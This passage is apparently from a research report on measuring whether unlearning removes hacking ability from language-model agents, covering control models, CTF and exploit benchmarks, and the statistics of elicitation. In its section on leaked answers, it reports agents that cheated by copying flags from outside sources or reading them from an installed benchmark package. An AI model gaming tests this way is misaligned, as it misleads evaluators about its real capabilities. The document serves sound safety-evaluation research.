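| General skill or reasoning fills the gap | Falls | Little change | Little change | Perhaps more exploration before the exploit |

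More than one explanation can be true of the same model. Unlearning might remove some needed facts and also make the model a slightly worse programmer. The evaluator then has to work out how much each effect contributed.

### The original model and the control-unlearned model

Comparison with the original model gives the total fall. It also shows whether the tasks were within the model's reach to begin with.

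The total drop in performance includes any harm that the unlearning procedure does regardless of the topic being unlearned. To estimate that harm, the developer can make a control-unlearned model by applying the same procedure to the original model with an unrelated forget set.

As an invented example, suppose the original model succeeds on 30% of a set of CTF tasks and the unlearned model on 18%. A control-unlearned model, from which the developer removed medieval history, succeeds on 24%. The total fall splits into two parts:

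$$\underbrace{30 - 18}_{\text{total fall: } 12} \;=\; \underbrace{(30 - 24)}_{\text{harm from the procedure: } 6} \;+\; \underbrace{(24 - 18)}_{\text{specific to cyber removal: } 6}$$

Without the control, the developer would have credited the removal of cyber knowledge with all 12 points. Only 6 are specific to it.

The split assumes that the two losses are additive. Proportionally, the procedure removed a fifth of the model's successes (30 to 24), and choosing cybersecurity as the subject removed a quarter of the rest (24 to 18). Publishing all three scores lets readers do either calculation. With 40 tasks, a 6-point difference is only two or three tasks, so a real experiment would need many more tasks or attempts.

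Scores on harmless tasks help interpret the 6 points. Suppose the original model solves 60% of a set of harmless terminal tasks, and the unlearned and control-unlearned models both solve 50%. In that case, removing cybersecurity did no more general damage than removing medieval history, and the 6 points are probably specific to security. If the unlearned model had solved only 40% of the harmless tasks, some of the 6 points would probably come from extra damage to its programming ability.

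Even if the models score equally on harmless tasks, the 6-point difference may not come entirely from lost hazardous knowledge. Some of it can come from losing harmless security knowledge, as Zephyr-7B did, or from a tendency to refuse or break down on security text. Comparing against the control-unlearned model doesn't account for these causes, because that model would refuse or break down on text about medieval history instead.

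In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) used a similar design but tested knowledge rather than hacking. They kept the model and the unlearning method fixed and varied only the subject. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They then unlearned each set separately and measured how much the model's perplexity rose. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the prediction loss, so a higher value means worse prediction.

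Su and colleagues found that gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity on average to 5.2 times its earlier value on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic, and 2.4 times on different topics. In a multiple-choice check, accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively. The harm to unrelated knowledge was not much smaller than the harm to related knowledge. The two gentler methods they tried raised perplexity much less, but a developer who skips the control cannot tell how much of this harm occurred.

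The side effects also varied with the forget set, so the choice of control subject matters. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, give direct evidence for one reason the effects vary. They used SGTM to train six models that differed in how much internal structure two subjects shared, then unlearned one subject with three methods. At the same level of forgetting, the models that kept the subjects most separate suffered about a quarter as much damage to the retained subject under two methods, and about three quarters as much under the third.

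Hacking probably shares much more with programming than medieval history does, so unlearning medieval history may harm the model's coding less than unlearning hacking does. The comparison would then overstate how much the loss of cyber knowledge lowered the model's score on the hacking tasks. A control subject closer to programming, such as computer graphics, would reduce this problem. But if unlearning computer graphics also removed coding skills that the hacking tasks require, the comparison would understate the effect of losing cyber knowledge.

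An evaluator could use both kinds of control. If the invented model succeeded on 28% of CTF tasks after unlearning medieval history and 22% after unlearning computer graphics, the estimate of the cyber-specific loss would range from 4 to 10 points. The developer would also have to remove each control subject as thoroughly as cybersecurity, for example by continuing until the exam score on each subject had fallen the same fraction of the way to the score expected from guessing.

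### Why comparing different models isn't enough

The available figures seem to show that existing models that know more about security don't hack any better. Someone might infer that removing the knowledge wouldn't matter, and that this work is therefore unnecessary. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* comes from Alias Robotics, which tested its own models, alias0 and alias1, alongside others. Its knowledge exam here is SecEval, a set of over 2,000 multiple-choice security questions, while Meta used WMDP-Cyber.

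| Source | Model | Knowledge exam | Cybench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIBench | alias0 | 78% | 14% |
| CAIBench | alias1 | 72% | 31% |
| CAIBench | Qwen3-32B | 71% | 10% |
| CAIBench | GPT-5 | 70% | 28% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 17.5% |
| Meta | Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 25.0% |
| Meta | Code World Model | 63.6% | 25.0% |
| Meta | gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 27.5% |

In Meta's tests, the model with the highest exam score solved the fewest Cybench tasks, and the one with the lowest score solved the most. The difference was only four tasks, which could easily be chance. Meta and CAIBench also used different scaffolds and numbers of attempts, so their rows aren't comparable with each other. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* reports a similar gap within a single model. GPT-4o answered 87.8% of multiple-choice questions about CTF knowledge correctly but solved 19.5% of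 CTF tasks.

This doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed the knowledge. These models differ in size, how much code they trained on, how well they use tools and how often they refuse. They differ much less in security knowledge, with SecEval scores of 70–78%. If all of them have enough knowledge for most tasks, the differences in their success will come mainly from other abilities, even if none of them could succeed without that knowledge.

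An intervention changes one model and leaves its other abilities alone as far as possible. In one that the survey describes, researchers added knowledge by giving a CTF agent a way to retrieve relevant security material. They also gave it better support for interacting with the target, and the number of tasks it solved rose from 39 to 73. Because they added both at once, the retrieved knowledge may not explain the whole gain. But the result suggests that information can matter a great deal to an agent, even though exam scores predict little across models. Removing knowledge is a different intervention and needs its own experiment.

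Comparing the unlearned model with a different one is still useful for checking whether a WMDP-Cyber score indicates the same ability after unlearning as it does in an ordinary model. Yi-34B scored 29.0% after RMU. An untouched model with that score would probably be very weak in general, and might be unable to run an agent's commands. Suppose that, in the invented example, an untouched model with the same WMDP-Cyber score as the unlearned model solves 1% of CTF tasks, while the unlearned model solves 18%. Judging the unlearned model by that score would then badly underestimate its ability.

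The weaker model differs in far more than its security knowledge, so the 17-point gap doesn't measure the effect of unlearning. Matching the two models' scores near 25% is also almost meaningless, because every model that guesses scores about the same, whether or not it can write code. The fairest choice would be the most capable untouched model with that score, preferably from the same family.

### A model that never learned the material

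A filtered model can show how well a model hacks if it never saw the hazardous text. In the invented example, if a filtered model with the same general ability also succeeds on 18% of CTF tasks, the unlearned model's remaining successes are about what general programming and reasoning would produce. If the filtered model succeeds on only 10%, the unlearned model has probably kept some ability that came from the hazardous text.

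SGTM and GRAM are meant to give a developer something close to a filtered model without a separate training run. The most detailed recent work on filtering itself is Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They removed medical knowledge while trying to keep biology. Earlier work mostly dropped whole documents, but they trained a classifier to mark individual tokens as medical. In one version, the model could read the marked tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, called removal, they also replaced each marked token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it.

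They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model trained with an amount of computation $C$ reaches a certain loss on medical text, let $C'$ be the computation with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss. Then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'}, \qquad \text{where } L_{\text{unfiltered}}(C') = L_{\text{filtered}}(C).$$

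For the largest model, token removal gave a slowdown of over 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for filtering by document. The token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The effect grew with model size.

A 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't mean the model was 7,000 times worse at medicine. Rathi and Radford point out that prediction loss also overstates the method's effect, because the filter acts directly on the tokens that the loss measures. They therefore tested the largest models on medical exams and open-ended health questions. The filtered models scored close to guessing on the exams and answered the health questions correctly much less often than the unfiltered model did. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in science outside biology and medicine barely changed. None of these tests involved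 carrying out a task.

Rathi and Radford also applied RMU to unfiltered models, using medical text as the forget set. At first, the RMU models predicted medical text much worse than the filtered ones. But when the researchers trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text, the RMU model caught up with the unfiltered baseline using 13 times fewer tokens than the model trained with token removal. An unlearned model can therefore perform worse than a filtered model but need much less training to recover the knowledge. To claim that an unlearned model is equivalent to one that never learned the material, a developer needs to show that it starts out performing as badly as a filtered model and takes about as long to relearn the material.

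A filtered model may be a poor reference for cybersecurity because text about attacks also teaches programming. A guide to exploiting memory errors, for example, explains how programs use memory, and a report on a web attack explains how a server handles requests. Without such text, the model may fail hacking tasks simply because it is worse at programming. Rathi and Radford themselves call filtering "a blunt instrument". Their classifier selects tokens about medicine, whereas an ideal filter would remove the tokens that improve the unwanted ability, wherever they occur. In cybersecurity, a similar classifier might discard a harmless explanation of network protocols and keep ordinary code that teaches the model most of what it needs to write an exploit.

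Filtering tokens instead of whole documents removes less useful text, because the filter can cut one passage from a document and keep the rest. In Rathi and Radford's 521-million-parameter models, token filtering reduced biology knowledge less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. It is unknown whether hacking can be separated from programming as well as medicine can from biology. A developer could test this by training another model with an equal amount of unrelated technical text removed and comparing the two on harmless programming tasks. If the cyber-filtered model does worse, its hacking score is too low to be a fair reference.

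Such models would have to be large. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they lacked the resources to train models big enough to show dangerous abilities. Even on medical exams, their models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak to give meaningful results, and hacking tasks demand more capability. But larger models might learn from the few hazardous passages that a filter misses, or look up what they need with a search tool.

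Rathi and Radford suggest training a filtered model for the public, then training the dual-use material back in for trusted users. A large company that did this might be able to afford the comparison, because it would already have versions of one model with and without the material. To match them, it would have to give the public version the same amount of extra training on harmless text, so that only the subject of that training differed. Anyone else will probably have to rely on the original and control-unlearned models, which require no training from scratch.

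## Choosing hacking tasks and counting successes

If the original model fails every hacking task, unlearning can't lower its score (a floor effect). Tasks that are too easy cause a ceiling effect, where an unlearned model could lose considerable ability and still solve them all. On a suitable task set, the original model's success rate is well away from both 0% and 100%, say between 30% and 70%.

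### Cybench at the floor and at the ceiling

Cybench, the collection that includes MOTP, went from too hard to too easy for AI models in two years. Zhang and colleagues took its 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They cover six categories: cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous. A rough measure of a task's difficulty is how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024, no model working without help solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes, and the best model solved 17.5% of the set. In 2026, Anthropic ran 35 of the tasks on its model Claude Mythos Preview, which solved each one in all ten attempts.

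To get more information from weak models, Zhang and colleagues split 17 of the tasks into a series of questions, as they did with MOTP. Agents finished the task in 11.8% of runs without the questions, and answered at least one question in 53.8% of runs with them. In an unlearning test, the questions could also serve as hints, to check whether the unlearned model fails because it lacks information.

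The ceiling has already misled people comparing ordinary models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked similar on cyber benchmarks where both scored near the maximum. Newer, harder benchmarks then showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

An evaluator can find tasks of the right difficulty by first running the original model on a large pool. But keeping the tasks it solved and reusing those results would bias the comparison. Suppose the original model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks and solves 30 of them. An unlearned model that had lost no ability would solve about 9 of those 30, so the score would appear to fall from 100% to 30%. The evaluator has to discard the trial results and run both models again on the chosen tasks.

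### Harder tests

CTF tasks contain weaknesses that were planted on purpose and confirmed to be exploitable. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) instead uses flaws from real software. Its first version had 898 flaws. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5 describes a version with 869: 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 186 in the Linux kernel.

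ExploitGym gives the agent a program's source code and an input that triggers a flaw in it. The agent has to turn that input into an exploit that runs code with privileges it shouldn't have, and then read a flag. ExploitGym therefore measures exploitation separately from the search for a flaw, whereas a CTF task usually tests both together. The software generates a new flag each time, so the model can't have memorised it. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt to check that the exploit used the intended flaw.

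Wang and colleagues can switch standard defences, such as randomised memory addresses, on or off, and can give or withhold a description of the flaw. An evaluator could use the defences to adjust the difficulty, and provide the description to see whether that information restores an unlearned model's success. Anthropic used the model under test as its own judge, but an unlearned model may have lost the knowledge it needs to recognise a valid exploit, so the same third model should judge both the original and unlearned models.

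ExploitGym is too hard for many of the models that outside researchers could apply unlearning to. GLM-5.1, an open model, succeeded on 4 of its 898 tasks within two hours. With so few successes, even a complete loss of ability would be hard to detect.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) deals with this by recording how far the agent gets. It uses 41 flaws in V8 and defines 16 capability flags in five tiers. Here a flag marks progress rather than being a secret string. A program checks each flag, often by hiding a random value that the agent can obtain only if its exploit works, so a false claim of success does not count. The last three columns give the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each tier in at least one of three attempts.

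| What the agent has to achieve | Flags | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the faulty code | 2 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw, for instance by crashing the program | 3 | 5 | 24 | 37 |
| Gain some control of memory inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| Read or change memory beyond the sandbox | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Redirect the program or run the agent's own code | 2 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

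Each tier has its own floor and ceiling. If Opus 4.7 were the original model in an unlearning experiment, a loss of ability could show only in the second and third rows. In the top row, the agent gets the official repair and can see from it which lines are faulty, and Opus 4.7 never gets as far as the bottom two. Similarly, *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a study of long exploitation runs, reports the share of runs that get beyond the sandbox, because several public models stall just short of that.

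Cyber ranges test a longer operation than most CTF tasks, which test a single skill on a single target. In a range, the agent attacks a simulated network and has to use what it gains on one machine to reach the next. Anthropic quotes results on three ranges from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network, "Doing Life" adds basic defences to a similar one, and "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system. The institute notes that nobody actively defends these networks or reacts to alarms, and that the agent starts with some access to the network.

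An evaluator who uses only three ranges learns a lot about a few scenarios. The scoring rule can also change how models rank. In its best attempt on Doing Life, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but on average it completed fewer steps than two earlier models. Anyone comparing an original and an unlearned model should decide beforehand whether to count the best attempt or the average.

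Scores on the harder tests still had room to rise in September 2026, when Anthropic reported that its newest model, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on both ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

### Sorting the tasks in advance

To check whether an unlearned model's failures are concentrated in tasks that depend on the removed hazardous knowledge, the evaluator has to identify those tasks before any model attempts them. After seeing the results, the evaluator can easily find a reason why a failed task must have needed that knowledge.

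Two security experts could identify the tasks that need removed knowledge by independently reading each task's files and official solution, with the forget set at hand. For every step, they would ask whether the agent needs a fact of the kind the forget set contains, and whether it could get that fact from the task itself, for example from source code or a manual on the machine. A task needs removed knowledge if at least one step depends on such a fact that the agent couldn't find there. Because the forget set is only a sample of the hazardous material, the experts should judge by subject matter rather than look for an exact passage. They would set aside the tasks on which they disagree.

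As an invented example, suppose the original model solves 40% of both groups. The unlearned model solves 20% of the tasks that need removed knowledge and 35% of the others. The loss specific to that knowledge is then

$$(40 - 20) - (40 - 35) = 15 \text{ percentage points.}$$

This comparison works only if the two groups of tasks are about equally hard. Otherwise, a general loss of ability could reduce successes more in one group and look like a loss of knowledge. First-solve times would help the evaluator match the groups by difficulty.

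The labels will never be exact, because an agent that had never read about MOTP's login mistake might still discover it by experiment, and the experts would have to guess how likely that is. If the unlearned model does just as badly on both groups, either the experts misjudged the tasks or the unlearning damaged more general abilities.

### Old answers and exposed flags

Players publish their solutions after a competition, so models may have been trained on the answers to older tasks. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested three models on NYU CTF Bench, a collection of tasks from 2017 to 2023, and in five live competitions in 2025. With two scaffolds and three attempts per task, the models averaged 14.4% on the old tasks and 6.3% on the live ones.

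Prior exposure may explain part of that gap. The old and new competitions had broadly similar difficulty ratings, but the ratings are coarse, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate contamination from difficulty. When they told the agent not to use anything it already knew about a task, successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, though the instruction may also have discouraged it from using legitimate knowledge.

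Published solutions to hacking tasks closely resemble the text in a cyber forget set, so an unlearned model may fail an old task only because unlearning removed a memorized solution. The evaluator should include tasks published after the original model's training cutoff and report the drop in success rate separately for old and new tasks. A large drop on only the old tasks would suggest that unlearning mostly removed memorized solutions.

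Live competitions provide new tasks, and CTFusion lets several agents enter under one team account without seeing each other's progress, so an original and an unlearned model could compete side by side. But Lee and colleagues measured success rates between 5% and 10% for each combination of model and scaffold, which leave little room to measure a drop after unlearning, and a competition ends before anyone can run many attempts.

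Answers can also leak during the test. When Lee and colleagues gave one agent web search, its success on the old tasks rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. They counted 71 attempts at cheating, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source. It once installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag from there. If the original and unlearned models both copied flags, they would get the same score whatever the unlearning had removed.

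Milner and colleagues traced the source of each captured flag and found that many came without a demonstrated exploit. Their software locates the first step at which the agent actually exploits the target and the first point at which the flag appears. A flag counts as earned if it appears on the target after an exploit. Of 1,056 recovered flags, 72.9% followed an executed attack. The agent worked out another 10.9% through reasoning that people checked, and the remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. On Cybench, the unsupported share was 31.0%.

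Most of the unsupported flags (151 of them) were exposed in the environment. Removing bad tasks wouldn't solve the problem, because on 40.3% of the 196 tasks where at least one model recovered the flag, some models carried out the attack and others didn't. Only five tasks exposed the flag to all six models. Searching the commands for suspicious words didn't distinguish earned flags from unsupported ones either, picking out 28.2% of the former and 29.0% of the latter. A person, or a model whose judgements people have checked, has to read each successful run. In a sample of 92 runs, security researchers agreed with the software on 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of those without a demonstrated exploit.

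Reading the transcripts of the runs matters more for an unlearned model than for an ordinary one, because the total number of flags captured can understate how much exploitation ability the model lost. Suppose the original model captures 30 flags, 20 by exploitation and 10 by finding them exposed. If unlearning halves the number captured by exploitation and the model still finds the 10 exposed flags, the total falls by only a third, from 30 to 20.

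### Credit for partial progress

An evaluator can compare how far agents got even when few of them finish a task. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepRed, a test that uses ten practice machines with published solutions. Each solution is divided into checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or getting a first foothold, and an agent's score is the share of checkpoints it reaches. In early trials, no agent took full control of any machine, so every pass-or-fail score would have been zero. The ten models' checkpoint scores ranged from 5% to 35%.

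Grading takes a lot of work. People needed several hours for their first transcripts and just under an hour later on, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues had one language model summarise each run and another mark the checkpoints. They compared the marks with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of marks on which two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% and would agree on 55% by chance, kappa is 0.78, which was the average among the human graders. The best pair of summarising and marking models reached 0.72 against the humans. With one summarising model, kappa was negative whichever model did the marking, so agreement was worse than chance. An unlearned model's transcripts may contain garbled text that ordinary ones don't, so people should check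 their automatic marks separately.

A total over checkpoints can hide a loss of ability or exaggerate it. Early checkpoints often require only routine exploration, which an unlearned model may do as well as before. But DeepRed's checkpoints come in a fixed order, so an agent that lacks one fact needed for the fourth of eight scores 3 out of 8, even if it could have completed the rest. Lee and Brumley also report how often runs that reached one tier went on to reach the next, which shows where agents get stuck. This can also mislead, because the runs that get far tend to involve easier flaws. The evaluator could instead start the original and unlearned models from the same saved state, just after the step that the unlearned model failed.

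Partial credit shouldn't replace the count of complete successes. An Anthropic test awards 0.2 for a crash and up to 1.0 for taking control of a program. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both scored above zero on about 80% of the targets, but Opus 5 took full control of 4 and Mythos 5 took full control of 13.

### How many tasks are enough

Suppose the original model solves 12 of 40 tasks (30%) and the unlearned model solves 8 (20%). If each model had faced its own random sample of tasks, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a chance error, would be

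$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{40} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{40}} \approx 0.096.$$

The 10-point fall is about one standard error. Its 95% interval runs from a gain of 9 points to a loss of 29, so the result is compatible with no effect and with the loss of nearly all the original model's ability. An evaluator who treats the samples as independent would need about 290 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point fall.

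In a matched comparison, however, both models attempt the same tasks, and the evaluator can use that. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only the original solves, $c$ the number that only the unlearned model solves, and $n$ the total. Tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. The difference is $(b-c)/n$, with standard error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

The same scores of 12 and 8 can then mean quite different things:

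| Both solve | Only the original | Only the unlearned model | Standard error, in points | Fall divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4.7 | 2.1 |

In the bottom row, pairing halves the standard error. Without pairing, that would take about four times as many tasks. But the formula understates the uncertainty when there are so few disagreements. If unlearning had no effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and all four would go the same way 12.5% of the time. Six out of six would be more convincing, because that would happen only about 3% of the time.

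If the unlearned model never solved a task that the original failed, about 80 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point fall. In practice it will solve some of these tasks, because agents vary from one attempt to the next, so the number needed will usually be between 80 and 290.

A developer who wants to show that a model can't hack may report no successes at all. The 95% upper bound is the success rate $p$ at which $n$ independent tasks would all fail only 5% of the time:

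$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This gives about 7% for 40 tasks and about 1% for 300. The bound applies to tasks like those in the test, so it doesn't cover an attacker who looks for an easier target.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A 2% chance per attempt becomes

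$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

over 100 attempts. Even a 1% chance, which 300 failed tasks can't rule out, becomes 63%.

Independence matters here because an average of 2% could mean that each attempt at any task has a 2% chance of success, or that the model always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the rest. In the latter case, 100 attempts at each task would still solve only 2% of them. Lee and Brumley found that when any attempt at a flaw gained some control of memory inside V8's sandbox, about 60–80% of the attempts at that flaw did. Success depended heavily on the flaw, so assuming independence would overstate the benefit of repeated attempts.

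An evaluator can avoid the assumption by attempting each task many times. With $m$ attempts and $s$ successes at one task, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-s}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}},$$

averaged over tasks. The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $m$ all failed. Two successes in ten attempts give a pass@3 of $1 - 56/120$, or about 53%.

A high $k$ suits a safety assessment, where one success may be enough to cause harm, but it can hide the effect of unlearning. Suppose the original model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt and the unlearned model has a 20% chance. Over three attempts, their chances of at least one success are 66% and 49%. Over twenty, they are 99.9% and 98.8%, so the difference almost disappears. Evaluators should therefore publish pass@1 as well.

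Repeated attempts at the same task don't count as new tasks. Suppose a model always solves 12 of 40 tasks and never solves the other 28. Ten attempts at each give 120 successes in 400. Treating those as 400 separate results would give a standard error of 2.3 points, but repeating the same tasks adds no information about how the model would do on a new one. The correct standard error is still 7.2 points, based on 40 tasks. Likewise, failing all 400 attempts at 40 tasks doesn't justify the 0.7% upper bound on the success rate that failing 400 different tasks would.

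Most cases lie in between. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task, then $k$ attempts at each of $n$ tasks carry about as much information as

$$\frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Anthropic tests models on exploiting a version of the Firefox browser with 50 categories of crash and five trials of each, 250 in all. If $\rho$ were 0.5, those trials would be worth about 83. The true number may be lower still, because the model sees the whole collection of crashes each time and may choose the same promising one from several starting points.

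To compare an original model with an unlearned one, the evaluator should average each model's attempts at each task, subtract one model's average from the other's, and calculate the standard error from the spread of those differences across tasks. The evaluator should also take care with related tasks, such as those built on flaws from the same project. ExploitGym's first version had 520 flaws in ordinary programs, which came from 161 projects, and all of ExploitBench's flaws come from V8. If unlearning removed what a model knew about V8, its ExploitBench score might fall sharply even if it could attack other software as well as before.

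## Elicitation: how hard to try before calling a failure inability

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance, from writing better prompts to training the model further. An agent that fails with a vague prompt and ten steps may succeed with a clear prompt and a hundred steps. An evaluator who makes too little effort may therefore conclude that unlearning removed an ability the model still has.

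Suppose an unlearned model fails MOTP, the login-page task from Cybench. It may be unable to solve the task, whatever help it gets. Its training may make it refuse. It may have been tested badly, for example with a poor prompt or too few steps. Or it may lack one piece of information, such as what a faulty check of one-time codes looks like, and succeed as soon as someone supplies it. An attacker might get past the refusals, improve the prompts and supply the missing facts, so an evaluator has to try the same before calling the failure inability.

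### Unwilling or unable

As OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) addressed refusal separately from ability in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained a version that refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its scores on general exams. They also trained the model to get better at hacking tasks. Removing refusals made no real difference to its hacking scores, because the original model had never refused in those tests.

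Meta, however, saw soft refusals from the same model in its own CTF tests. The disagreement could be due to differences between the tasks, or OpenAI may have missed soft refusals in its count.

This kind of training is harder to interpret with an unlearned model, because it may restore the removed knowledge as well as stop the refusals. If the hacking score recovers, the evaluator can't tell which effect caused it. But as long as the training text taught nothing about hacking, the ability must already have been in the weights, so the earlier failures were not due to inability.

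### Levels of effort

An evaluator can increase the effort in steps and measure both the original and the unlearned model at each one.

| Effort | What the evaluator adds | What it means if the unlearned model catches up | Who could do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and attempts | Tuned prompts, more steps, more tries | The first test was too weak | Anyone who can use the model as an agent |
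| Reference material | Notes on the removed subject | The model lost recall but can apply what it reads | Anyone who can find the notes |
| Standard tools | Common security software, web search | The model lost something that a tool can supply | Anyone who can connect the tools |
| Further training | Changes to the model's weights | Depends on what the training text contained and how much of it there was | Anyone who can retrain the model |

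Testing both models matters because extra help usually benefits any agent. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the original model starts at 30% and the unlearned model at 18%. If a better scaffold raises them to 40% and 28%, the 12-point gap remains, and the scaffold has recovered none of the loss specific to unlearning. If it raises them to 32% and 30%, the gap shrinks to 2 points, so most of the apparent loss came from the poor scaffold.

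### Settings and attempts

In 2025, government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission tested how much an agent's settings affect its score. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two open models, E and F, on the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier ones from the InterCode collection. Each model attempted each task ten times. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

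Most changes made little difference. Two alternative prompts had no significant effect. When the testers removed the agent's Python tool, it often ran Python from the command line instead. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens added almost no successes, even though Model E had hit the lower limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Model E did worse at high temperature, the setting that makes a model's choices more random. (The report's summary names Model F instead, but its detailed results point to E.)

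Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, found much larger effects. Their agent used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, and solved 58% of 36 InterCode tasks in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds. They raised this to over 81% with eight hours of computing on one H100 AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. The most effective change was having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure.

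Part of that gain comes from counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. The two studies also started with different budgets. Wei and colleagues began with 20 rounds, where more rounds and attempts still helped. Seah and colleagues began with 2.5 million tokens, although their models' gains had become small before 1 million. An evaluator who tests only one budget can't know whether a larger one would help. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score levels off, and publishing evidence that it has.

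The original and unlearned models may stop improving at different numbers of steps. The unlearned model could need many more if it has to work out by experiment what the original remembers, so a step limit set where the original stopped improving might be too low for it.

Allowing more steps doesn't help an agent that gives up. Model F abandoned about 40% of its failed attempts, while Model E abandoned fewer than 10% but often repeated the same failing action. Wei and colleagues removed the give-up command from their scaffold. An evaluator could do the same for both models, in case unlearning has made one of them quit sooner.

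Some failures come from faults in the test. Seah and colleagues searched the transcripts for signs of faults such as unavailable services and missing files, and found them in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. One task's instructions named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Such faults can hide a difference between the original and unlearned models if both get stuck. They can also exaggerate the difference if unlearning has slightly damaged the model's general ability, so that only the original finds a way around the fault.

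Models respond differently to settings such as temperature, so identical settings can favour one model over the other. An evaluator should first run both models with the same settings, then spend the same effort tuning each on tasks kept out of the final test. Wei and colleagues kept 54 InterCode tasks for development and tested on the other 36.

### Giving the knowledge back

Giving an unlearned model notes on the removed subject tests whether it has lost more than recall. The notes should explain a type of flaw in general terms, as a textbook would, without describing the task's solution. Otherwise even a model with little skill could get the flag by following them.

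Suppose the notes raise the original model from 30% to 31% and the unlearned model from 18% to 29%. The original model gained almost nothing because it could already recall the material. The unlearned model recovered nearly all of its loss, so it must still be able to apply that material to a real machine. The evaluator should also try notes of the same length on an irrelevant subject, to check that the extra text doesn't change the scores by itself.

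If the notes don't help, the result is harder to interpret. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, although they had never learned the material.

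O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a method applied after training that changes a model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. Circuit-broken models often failed even when the prompt contained the answer. An RMU model given notes on hacking might fail in the same way. That failure would mean the model had lost the ability to read that kind of text, but it wouldn't show that the knowledge is gone from its weights.

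The evaluator can check whether the unlearned model can read the notes by asking simple questions whose answers appear in them. If the model can't answer, its failure on the hacking task is weak evidence about its skill. If it answers but still can't use the facts on the target machine, it has probably either lost more than recall or never had the skill. The evaluator can tell which from the original model's score on the same task.

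Web search and security software can supply some of the same knowledge without anyone writing notes. A common tool may carry out a technique the model has lost, and its manual may explain when to use it. But agents don't always use these resources. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a web browser and blocked sites that contained solutions to the tasks. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to search in 74% of attempts, and a search turned up something useful in only 4% of attempts. No cybersecurity knowledge had been unlearned from that model, so it may have had less to look up. An unlearned model might benefit more, or it might not know what to search for.

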